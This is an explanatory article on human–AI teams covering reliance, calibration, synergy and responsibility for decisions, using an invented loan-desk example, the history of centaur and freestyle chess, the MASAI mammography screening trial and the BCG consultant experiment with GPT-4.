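# Human–AI teams: centaur collaboration, reliance on AI and responsibility for decisions

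## What is meant by a human–AI team, reliance and responsibility

A human–AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system working towards a shared goal, each depending on what the other does. Researchers study such teams in hospitals, offices, aircraft and video games. They often ask whether people and AI decide better together than either would alone, and who is responsible for a decision that goes wrong.

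In one common arrangement, a person sees an AI's recommendation and then makes the final decision, for example on a bank loan. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) opens with an imagined bank where an internal audit finds that an "AI-assisted" lending team has been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The loan officer insists that she followed the workflow. The vendor replies that its model only recommended outcomes, and the compliance unit cannot find any single action that caused the harm.

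Suppose a self-employed applicant asks such a bank for a loan. The software recommends refusing it, and the officer looks over the file and signs the refusal. Months later the audit shows that the applicant had met the bank's criteria, so the officer followed a wrong recommendation.

Whether the officer and the software make up a team depends on what "team" means, and the term has no agreed definition. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) points out that researchers apply it both to one person and an AI checking faces at the door of a restricted building and to two people and an AI taking reconnaissance photographs from the air. The usual definitions mention shared goals and complementary abilities, but they give no test for telling an AI teammate from an AI tool, and it is unclear what it would mean to share a goal with an AI. The paper borrows more precise terms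 from the psychology of human teams. In those terms, the interdependence at the loan desk is "sequential", because the officer cannot act until the software has produced its output. It would be "reciprocal" if she could question the recommendation and get a revised one back.

"Centaur", a term this field took from chess, is narrower. It means a human and an AI acting as one player or decision-maker, with the human choosing what each does. The loan officer is a doubtful case because, although she and the software produce a single decision, the bank's workflow settled in advance who does what. An officer who could leave routine files to the software and keep the unusual ones for herself would fit the term better. Studies of office work use "centaur" more specifically for a user who keeps the AI's share of the work separate from their own, and "cyborg" for one who interweaves the two at every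 step.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Much later work takes this distinction from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (*Human Factors*, 2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the system, and the person acts on that intention only as far as circumstances allow. Other writers define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which is closer to action. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses that definition but still treats acting on advice as separate from trust.

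People who trust a system more don't always rely on it more. A loan officer who doubts the software may still sign whatever it recommends because she has forty files to clear before five o'clock. Her colleague may trust it completely but assess every large loan by hand because a branch rule requires it. He would score higher on a trust questionnaire, but the record of their decisions would show that she relied on the software more. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk.

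Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The officer who signed the mistaken refusal overrelied. She would have underrelied if the software had correctly recommended approval and she had refused the loan anyway. Older research on autopilots and factory controls uses the similar terms "misuse" and "disuse". People should aim for appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

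That standard applies case by case, so counting how often someone follows the AI can mislead. An officer who accepts every recommendation will do well if the system is accurate, even though she has not distinguished good recommendations from bad ones. Agreement with the AI also may not show reliance on it. If the officer would have refused the self-employed applicant on her own reading of the file, the recommendation changed nothing. Checking this requires a record of her judgement from before she saw the recommendation.

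"Overreliance" also sounds more accusatory than it is. Under the case-by-case definition, it depends on whether the recommendation was wrong, so a conscientious officer can overrely on a recommendation even when nothing in the file would have revealed its flaw. Ibrahim and colleagues use the word somewhat more widely, to include handing a system a decision that the person should have kept, and add that overreliance is typically unintentional.

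Calibration is the match between how reliable a person thinks the AI is and how reliable it really is. If the software is right on 90 of every 100 applications, an officer who believes it is right on 99 trusts it too much, and one who believes it is right on 70 trusts it too little. Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust changes as the system's capability changes. Specificity is how far that trust attaches to particular functions or occasions instead of to the system as a whole.

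Suppose the software is right for 77 of 80 salaried applicants and 13 of 20 self-employed ones, or 90 of 100 overall. An officer who puts its accuracy at 90 per cent is right about the average, but if she is equally confident in every recommendation, she will trust it too much for self-employed applicants. Even if she knew the figures for both groups, she would not know which seven of the 20 recommendations for self-employed applicants were wrong. Calibration helps a person decide which cases to check more closely, but appropriate reliance also requires finding the errors.

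### Augmentation and synergy

Whether the officer and the software do well together depends on what they are compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, distinguish two comparisons. Human augmentation means that the human–AI combination performs better than the human alone. Synergy means that it performs better than either the human or the AI alone.

An invented example of 100 applications shows how the first can happen without the second. The officer forms a view of each application, sees the recommendation and then decides. When the recommendation agrees with her view, she keeps her view.

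| Officer's first view | AI's recommendation | Applications | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 74 | 74 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 87 |

The officer alone would have decided 80 applications correctly, and the software alone 90. Together they decide 87 correctly, so there is human augmentation but no synergy. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) states the conditions formally. Let X be the correct answer, H the human's answer, A the AI's answer and F the final decision. Synergy requires both human augmentation, Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X), and AI augmentation, Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X). The first condition holds here, since 0.87 is greater than 0.80, but the second fails, since 0.87 is less than 0.90.

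The table also shows how synergy is connected to reliance. Compared with working alone, the officer gained 11 correct decisions by switching to good recommendations and lost 4 by switching to bad ones. Compared with the software working alone, she gained 2 correct decisions by overruling bad recommendations and lost 5 by overruling good ones. In a set-up like this one, a person has to overrule more bad recommendations than good ones to do better than the AI. The most correct decisions they could reach together is 96, because both were wrong in the other four cases.

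People who talk about the potential of human–AI combinations usually mean synergy, according to *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), since otherwise they would use the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. By that reasoning, the bank in the example should remove the officer, but besides accuracy it may want a person who can explain a refusal and answer for it, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

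### Four senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible for the refusal?" can mean at least four things: who caused it, who deserves blame for it, who feels responsible for it, and who has to answer for it to an employer or a court. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to give conditions for most of these. Feeling responsible, which is a state of mind, is not one of its categories.

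Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to establish. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The officer's signature meets this test, because the recommendation and the workflow would not have produced a refusal without it. If she would otherwise have approved the loan, the recommendation meets it too, and so may the vendor's choice of training data and the bank's decision to buy the product. The test does not rank these causes, and it allows an AI system to count as one of them.

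Porter and colleagues propose more conditions for deserving blame. The person must have been a cause of the outcome, had a practical option of acting otherwise, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. If the applicant's tax returns were in the file and the loan officer never opened them, the officer looks blameworthy. If the screen hid them, or if the bank allowed her ninety seconds a file and disciplined staff who overrode the software, she looks less blameworthy and her managers more so. Porter and colleagues hold that the software cannot deserve blame because it cannot choose to act differently, and they describe the view that AI systems are not moral agents as dominant among philosophers.

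How responsible people feel may not match how much blame or credit they deserve. A careful officer may lose sleep over the refusal, while a careless one blames the computer. Nyilasy and colleagues study people who take responsibility for a team's error although nothing shows that they did wrong. Onlookers also judge how much blame or credit each party should get. Dividing up responsibility in this way, whether for oneself or for others, is called responsibility attribution, and it too can differ from what the parties deserve.

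People are answerable, or accountable, for a decision when they are required to explain it and bear its consequences, regardless of whom others blame. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" differently, to mean deserving blame.) Inside an organisation, who is answerable depends largely on the tasks and duties attached to each job. Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*, mention three ways in which such duties go wrong: nobody has the duty, two people have it, or the person who has it hasn't been told. At the bank, the officer may assume that compliance tests the software for errors on self-employed applicants, while compliance assumes that she catches them.

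In common-law countries, someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. Under vicarious liability, an employer can also be liable for an employee's wrong. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so the software cannot owe the applicant a duty or pay compensation.

These conditions make the four senses easy to distinguish. Suppose the screen hid the tax returns and the officer did everything her job required, but she still feels responsible for the refusal. She caused it, but she does not deserve blame. The head of lending, who never saw the file and has no feelings about it, may have to explain the refusal to the board because he runs the department. Suppose instead that the officer ignored the tax returns and a court orders the bank to compensate the applicant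 for her negligence. She deserves blame, whether or not she blames herself, and the bank has to pay for the wrong she committed. In both cases, the software is responsible only in the sense that it was a cause of the refusal.

### Tool or teammate

In such cases, people often ask whether the AI is a tool or a teammate. Ten researchers analysed that question in *Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, a conceptual paper presented at the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026. *Tool or Team-Mate?*, an article from RC Trust, the German research centre where two of them work, explains their argument that the question combines three separate ones.

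The functional question is what the system can do. The lending software processes applications and recommends decisions, and it may or may not be able to refuse a loan without a signature. A second question is how people experience the system, since one officer may consult it as she would a colleague and another may treat it as a form to get through. The normative question is what role and responsibilities the system should have, including whether it should ever refuse a loan on its own, how much control the officer should keep, and who stays accountable. The software might do work that a junior underwriter used to do, and the officer might think of it as part of the team, but neither fact would make it fit to bear a duty to the applicant.

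In practice, the word people use for an AI often implies a view of the team, reliance and responsibility. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed designers and developers about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When these practitioners framed a model as a tool, they assumed that a person makes the decision and owns the outcome, and they attributed errors to the tool's limitations or to misuse. When they framed it as a teammate, they were often unsure who was responsible for an error. Whether organisations should call an AI a "teammate" at all is disputed.

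Role presentation is what an organisation or designer calls the AI, and role perception is what the user takes it to be. The bank may introduce the software in training slides as "your lending partner" while officers go on treating it as a form. Officers may also treat the software as a partner when the official policy calls it a "decision-support tool", if it has a first name and chats. Even small features of an interface can affect role perception. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) describes a writing system whose designers meant its summaries as annotations. Users took them as suggestions for text to include, partly because of a button. After the designers replaced the button with one marked "Copy to Clipboard", the AI came across as more passive.

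Telling half the participants in an experiment that an AI is a tool and the other half that it is a teammate varies only how the AI is presented, so the experimenter has to measure separately how participants see it. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) measured this with one scale for "tool", another for "teammate" and a slider between the two, because a person may well see the same AI as both.

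## Centaur chess from 1998 to today

Centaur chess allows players to consult a computer during a game, which most chess tournaments treat as cheating. Each player or team works with one or more engines, programs that search through possible continuations and score the resulting positions, and a human decides which move to play. Chess gives unusually clear evidence about such pairings because every game has a definite result and engines can also play alone.

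Much of a centaur player's work comes before the game. The player searches databases of past games for openings that suit the opponent, then runs engines on those openings to look for strong moves that nobody has played. Once the game starts, the player forms a plan and picks a few candidate moves that fit it. The engines score each candidate in pawns, where +0.50 means White is better by about half a pawn. Two engines often score the same position differently because their programmers gave different weights to features such as an exposed king. Players therefore run several engines and look more closely where the scores differ.

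The player also decides where the engines should search deeper. An engine cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and scores the position there. It misses what happens just beyond that point, a weakness known as the horizon effect. If an engine looks ten moves ahead and the player enters the first six moves of a plan before restarting the search, the engine reaches sixteen moves into that line. Searching every line that far would take vastly longer, so a player who guesses well which line to extend can find things the engine alone would miss. The player then compares the lines and chooses a move, which need not be the one with the highest score.

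### From "consultation chess" to León

In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in *New Scientist* a new kind of "consultation chess" with a person and a machine as partners. He wrote that this was possible because chess programs had become good at brute calculation. The idea had its first prominent trial in 1998, a year after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player. Kasparov played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had a PC beside him and an hour for each game.

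Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls the match as exciting and disturbing. The computer would catch tactical blunders, so both players could think more about strategy. They still made plenty of mistakes, because the clock left little time to consult the machine. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, and he attributes the difference to the computers, which cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. His explanation is plausible, but it is based on ten games between two people, and their inexperience with the new format could also have affected the result.

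### The 2005 freestyle tournament

León later held more events for elite grandmasters, but "freestyle" tournaments let anyone enter, alone or in a team, with any help they liked. The best-known series had eight events between 2005 and 2008 on Playchess, a server run by the German company ChessBase. The series' sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, was also developing Hydra, a supercomputer with special chess hardware. The group entered two versions of Hydra in the first tournament.

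Both versions of Hydra were eliminated in the main event, before the knockout rounds, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Many people had expected Hydra to win. The 16-processor version played without human involvement and came 24th, with 3.5 points from eight games. The 32-processor version had some human help and came 16th, with 4 points. Its operators had installed new software two days before the start and had not fully tested it. An unknown entry called ZackS scored 6.5 points, one more than anyone else, after winning the qualifier by the same margin.

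Six of the eight quarter-finalists were grandmasters or international masters working with computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). The seventh was Dieb Fritz, a server with four processors that ran commercial engines without human intervention. It lost to Vladimir Kosyrev, a grandmaster with a weaker machine. In one of their games, the engine's own pawns hemmed in its bishop from move 17, and the engine lost the resulting endgame more than twenty moves later. The commentator wondered whether Kosyrev had foreseen that endgame, which was much too far ahead for the engines of the time to foresee.

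The eighth team, ZackS, won the final against Vladimir Dobrov, a Russian grandmaster who worked with computers and a colleague rated above 2600. The members of ZackS then identified themselves as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire who used three ordinary PCs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) lists their US ratings as 1685 and 1398, about a thousand points below some of the grandmasters they had faced.

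Chess ratings follow the Elo system, which predicts a player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point. For a player whose opponent has a rating D points higher, the prediction is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With a rating difference of 1,000, the weaker player should score about three points in a thousand games. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly supplying the moves. He denied it and joked that the rules would have allowed help from the devil.

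### How the winners worked

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They relied mainly on two engines, Shredder and Fritz, and occasionally consulted two more. They usually chose three or fewer candidate moves, based on their own experience of similar positions or on agreement between the engines. Each man analysed different lines, and when one found something strong, they examined it together and compared the engines' scores. They knew which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge, and they considered getting past the horizon effect one of their strengths.

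They had also tested their openings at length, and Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on Playchess. They used this preparation in the third game of the final. In the first game, Dobrov had met their preferred line against the Sicilian Defence with a sequence they could not overcome, so they switched to another line that Stephen had tried in hundreds of engine games. They chose their seventh move partly because they expected Dobrov, who seldom played this defence, to give the reply they had prepared for. When he began taking two or three minutes a move, they concluded that he was on unfamiliar ground. On move 16 they pushed a pawn, an idea Stephen had found months earlier in a correspondence game. Opening books rated the position as fine for Black because White usually retreated a bishop there instead.

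At move 23 nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. Cramton and Stephen moved their queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns. They played the pawn move a turn later. Fritz continued to score the position slightly in Black's favour for some moves, and Dobrov resigned on move 58. The override was modest, and the opening had probably done more to win the game. But the override depended on a judgement about which plans were available to an opponent, which an engine's score does not express.

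The method worked less well in very complicated positions, where an hour was not enough to settle the questions the two of them raised. In one quarter-final game, they spent much of their time on a possible knight sacrifice, then chose a poor move and nearly lost. In the next game, they had their opponent in trouble but, "after a little arguing", missed the best continuation.

### What one tournament can support

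Kasparov concluded from the event that a "weak human" with a machine and a better process could beat a powerful computer playing by itself. He found it more surprising that such a team could also beat strong players who had machines but a worse process. By process he meant mainly the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions.

Luck is a poor explanation of Cramton and Stephen's victory. They played at least 23 games and finished a full point clear in both of the opening stages, although only one of the four games in the final was decisive. The evidence for the comparison with strong computers is weaker. The unassisted Hydra played eight games in the main event, and the other Hydra had a human helper and untested software. Dieb Fritz, which also played unassisted, came sixth out of more than forty entrants. An entry from the Hydra project won the next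 tournament in the series, and Cramton and Stephen won none of the remaining seven.

Kasparov's more striking comparison, with grandmasters who had computers, depends on knowing that the grandmasters' process was inferior, but nobody recorded that process. ChessBase noted at the time that most of the other quarter-finalists declined to say much about their methods, so the main evidence that those methods worked badly is that the teams lost. Strong players also did well in the tournament overall, since ZackS was the only untitled human team in the last eight. Konstantin Orfenov, an amateur who finished 27th, concluded that a grandmaster with an engine was a "killer combination" against an engine alone.

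"Weak human" is questionable too. Cramton and Stephen were weak at unaided chess, but few people can have had more practice with engines. Whether that experience counts as process or skill matters to anyone who wants to copy their success, because another team could adopt a written procedure for comparing candidate moves within a week but could not quickly acquire the judgement that comes from 10,000 engine games. The 2005 result shows that two amateurs could beat grandmasters when both sides had computers, but it cannot separate the effect of the amateurs' procedure from that of their preparation and experience.

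### Freestyle teams against engines alone

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, had far more games to work with and graded moves instead of counting wins. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) covers 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. A performance was one entrant's play in an event, or in a ten-game stretch of a longer match, and had to include at least 100 moves. Regan ran a newer engine, Stockfish 4, on every position and compared its choices with the moves played.

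His first measure, move-matching, is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's top choice. Freestyle teams produced eight of the ten best performances, 42 of the best 50 and 85 of the best 100. The two groups were almost equal in size, so freestyle teams would have taken about half of the places if both groups had matched Stockfish equally often.

The other measure, average error, is how much worse the played moves were than Stockfish's choices, as scored by Stockfish. Regan calculated it both from raw differences in score and from differences scaled down in lopsided positions, because humans, and to a slightly lesser degree engines, make larger raw errors when one side is ahead. He left out positions in which either side led by more than three pawns. On both versions, freestyle teams had a slightly higher average error than the engines.

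The two measures can rank teams differently. In an invented example, one team matches Stockfish on 70 of 100 moves and loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the other 30, for an average error of 0.03 pawns. A second team matches on only 60 moves but loses a twentieth of a pawn on each of the other 40, for an average of 0.02. The second team matches Stockfish less often, but its other moves are closer in strength to Stockfish's choice.

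Regan traces the shortfall on average error to one set of engine games, from a testing group called CEGT, which had lower average error than games from other computer events. CEGT allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move. Some of the engines' advantage may therefore have come from extra time.

Using Stockfish to judge the moves could also bias the results. In an earlier version of the study, Regan had used an engine called Rybka 3, and many freestyle teams had relied on older versions of Rybka. Their moves might have matched Rybka 3's simply because related programs tend to choose the same moves. Switching to Stockfish removed most of that problem, since in 2005–2008 it existed only as an ancestor called Glaurung. But Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players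 did, so the measures would count a team's deep idea as a mistake if Stockfish missed it. Regan argues that a quick analysis can still track the overall quality of play. If he is right, the best freestyle teams of those years played about as well as the best engines, or perhaps somewhat better.

### Which human skill counts

Centaur tournaments can also show which people make good partners for an engine. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) followed the same players through conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. In engine tournaments the programs play by themselves, but people select and tune them beforehand. The data cover every official centaur and engine tournament held up to 2017 and the participants' conventional games since 2000, for a total of 112 players in 3,281 tournaments.

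| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games that ended in a draw | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length, in moves by each side | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Change in chance of winning when a player's chess rating is one standard deviation higher | +22 points | none detected | none detected |

In conventional chess, a rating one standard deviation higher (about 183 points) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and cut the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur games, a player's own rating had no detectable effect on wins and only a very small effect on losses. Facing a higher-rated opponent still made a win slightly less likely, but the coefficient was a tenth the size of the one for conventional games. The levelling that Kasparov noticed in León thus appears in a much larger sample. Computers also removed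 most blunders, cutting exceptionally bad moves to 0.16 times their conventional rate. Exceptionally good moves became rarer too, at 0.42 times their conventional rate.

The engines' ratings did not predict who won either, in the 499 centaur games for which Krakowski and colleagues included them. They argue that anyone can download a top engine free or for little money, so it gives nobody a lasting advantage.

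A player's record in earlier centaur tournaments, which the researchers treat as a measure of skill at working with engines, did predict wins. A player one standard deviation higher on this measure was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game, about a third of the effect of chess rating in conventional games. Adding the players' records to the statistical model raised its pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, from 14.2 to 15.9 per cent. The skill seems to be real, but most of the variation in results has other causes. In engine tournaments, a similar measure predicted fewer losses, but that finding is based on only 122 games and was not statistically significant in a subset of 74.

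This skill had no clear connection with chess ability. Krakowski and colleagues could trace the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments, and ten of them had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1,994, below the usual threshold for an expert. The average rating in centaur events fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014, but the researchers found the same pattern in 2005–2008 alone, before most of that decline. This suggests that the pattern didn't arise simply because the best chess players stayed away.

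These findings support the part of Kasparov's claim that seemed most surprising, that grandmasters' superior understanding of chess gave them little advantage once everyone had an engine. They provide less evidence about process, because a record of past wins shows that some people are consistently better at centaur chess but not what they do differently. Krakowski and colleagues looked for an account of how people add value in engine tournaments and found none, perhaps because competitors keep their settings secret. Centaurs in this sample played against other centaurs, so the results don't show whether any of them would have beaten an engine playing alone, which is required for synergy.

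### The shrinking human share

By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written about freestyle chess as a model for future work, found it hard to see a large advantage for centaurs over engines alone. In 2017 Kasparov still believed that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best computers. That year an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third. A single tournament is weak evidence, as it was in 2005, but correspondence chess also suggests that centaurs no longer have a large advantage over engines alone.

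The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines and gives them days to think about each move, so its world championship has become a centaur tournament. Players now rarely win a game in the finals, according to records kept by CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

| World final | Years | Games counted | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 25.9% |
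| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 54.4% |
| 21st | 2005–2008 | 105 | 68.6% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 136 | 82.4% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 87.5% |

Draws were already becoming more common before engines were strong enough to help, so engines cannot account for the whole rise. The apparent recovery in decisive games in the 32nd final came mostly from one player, who finished last and lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner. Among the other 16 finalists, at least 116 of 120 games were drawn.

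Jon Edwards, an American, won that final with a score of +2, meaning two more wins than losses. Hans Berliner had won the title in 1968 with +12. Edwards admits in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he had considerable luck and that one of his wins came from a clerical error. He reports that strong correspondence events now regularly finish without a single win. The 33rd final ended in 2025 with ten joint champions.

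Draws are also common well below championship level. In a seven-player preliminary group on the ICCF server in 2025, six players rated from 1938 to 2410 drew every game among themselves and shared first place. By the Elo formula, the strongest of the six should have scored about 94 per cent against the weakest. The seventh player, rated 1525, lost every game, so access to the same software does not make all players equally strong.

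With so few wins, accidents can decide a tournament. In a correspondence world cup that finished in June 2026, several players forfeited games on time, which significantly disturbed the standings, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final*. The competition used Chess960, a variant that makes memorised openings far less useful by shuffling the pieces' starting positions.

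The high draw rate shows that whatever people add now seldom wins games against an opponent with similar equipment, but it does not prove that they add nothing. If careful play by both sides leads to a draw, as many players believe, a centaur could play slightly better than an engine and still draw nearly every game. No unassisted engine plays in the world finals for comparison.

In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) says he thinks human players still add something. He denies that the best computers simply prevailed in his final, and says that the new opening moves and long manoeuvres in his recent games were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He thinks engines still fall short when the pawns are locked in place and a player needs a plan lasting dozens of moves, especially as the opening gives way to the middlegame.

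Some of his earlier wins show what he means. In one game, a well-known opening book gave only castling at move 21, and engines of the time also scored it highest because it left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the extra pawn could not win because Black could block it. He moved a rook instead and reached a winning endgame, though its outcome was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate. In a 2017 game, he played a new twelfth move that he had prepared beforehand. At a shallow search depth, the move appeared to lose a piece, and its purpose became clear only four moves later.

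Both games were played before engines built on neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from large numbers of games, became widely available. Edwards writes that with these engines in use, long manoeuvring in fixed positions is perhaps the main hope left for humans. He tried it in the world final against the Russian player Sergey Osipov, with a four-step plan to lure one of Black's pawns down the board and then attack on the other side. By move 71 the pawn had advanced partway. Edwards believed he could force it further, but that would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules then allow a player to claim a draw. He tried another approach, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

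## Ways of dividing work between people and AI outside chess

A centaur chess player decides which moves the engine examines, how long it searches and what to play. Few people have that much freedom when they use AI at work. A bank, hospital or army usually fixes in advance whether a person or the AI handles a case first, which of them makes the final decision and what information the person sees. Those choices determine which mistakes someone can still catch.

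Organisations mostly divide work between people and AI in six ways, and many workplaces combine them. The last one in the table involves agents, which are AI programs that carry out a task over many steps with little human input.

| Arrangement | Who acts first | Who decides | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises, human decides | Usually the AI | The human | The case and a recommendation |
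| AI drafts, human reviews | The AI | The human, by editing or approving | A finished draft, sometimes with the material behind it |
| Cases sorted between them | The AI | Depends on the case | Only some cases, or all cases with a risk score |
| Independent judgements combined | Both, separately | A fixed rule or a third party | The case without the AI's answer |
| Interwoven work | They alternate | The human, at least formally | A running exchange |
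| Human supervises agents | The human, by setting a goal | The AI at each step, unless the human steps in | Progress reports, alerts and requests for approval |

When an AI advises a person, as at the loan desk, errors get through because the person relies on it too much or too little. Having the AI write a draft changes what happens if the person does nothing. A loan officer who ignores a recommendation still has to decide, but if she leaves a draft refusal letter unchanged, it goes out with its errors. She also has to notice what is missing from the draft, such as information from a tax return the software never opened.

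Sorting creates a risk at an earlier stage. Suppose the bank lets the software approve clear applications and passes only the doubtful ones to the officer. If the software wrongly classifies a bad application as clear, she never sees it, however carefully she reviews the others. She will not find out about the error unless someone checks a sample of the approved applications.

If the officer and the software judge each application separately, the bank can look for errors where they disagree. In the earlier example of 100 applications, they would agree on 78 and disagree on 22. A second officer could decide the 22, and would have to get at least 17 right for the bank to do better than the software alone. This check would miss the four applications that the first officer and the software both got wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

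In interwoven work, a person forms a view by talking to the AI, so they have no separate judgement to compare with the AI's. When a person supervises an AI agent, the danger is that it does harm between checks. It may already have sent a payment or deleted a file by the time the supervisor reads the report.

### Sorting mammograms by risk score

Some of the strongest evidence on sorting comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every woman's X-rays. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening.

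In the AI group, software first scored each scan's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas. The software therefore both sorted the scans and advised the radiologists, but at least one radiologist read every scan.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent with ordinary double reading, in which each mammogram is read twice. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. Interim results had already shown a 44 per cent cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography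 finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

The arrangement is most vulnerable when the software badly underrates a cancer, because that one error weakens several safeguards at once. If a tumour scores 3, only one radiologist reads the scan, the software adds no marks to it, and the radiologist sees a reassuring score beside it.

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, are a good check on this danger. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided beforehand that the top of this range must be below 20 per cent more, so the AI group narrowly passed.

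Together with the percentages caught, these rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous tumours that radiologists caught early, and others may never have harmed the woman, but two years of follow-up is too short to tell them apart.

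The trial tested the sorting, the scores and the marks as a package, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Radiologists with AI did better than pairs of radiologists, with far fewer readings, which is augmentation. But the trial had no group in which the software read scans alone, so it doesn't show whether there was synergy.

### How consultants divided their own work

In the Swedish trial, a protocol divided the work between people and AI, but consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had to decide the division themselves when researchers gave them GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2023. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first reported the experiment in a 2023 working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, and *Organization Science* published it in 2026.

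In the experiment, researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half of them worked on 18 creative and analytical tasks for developing a new product. On average, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and gave better answers.

The other half worked on a business problem using company figures and interviews. The researchers had chosen it because GPT-4 could not solve it reliably. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports very different results for this group.

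| Harder problem | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average rating for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The groups that got more answers wrong also wrote more coherent answers. A manager who reviewed their work for coherence might easily have preferred it, which is a serious problem whenever a human reviews an AI's drafts. The "jagged technological frontier" in the paper's title is the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly. Two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can fall on opposite sides of it.

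The 2023 paper also described two styles of working with GPT-4, centaur and cyborg. Steven Randazzo and colleagues later examined nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and 244 consultants and added a third style, the self-automator. Four members of the team summarise the findings in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026). They classify the styles by who chooses what to do and who works out how to do it.

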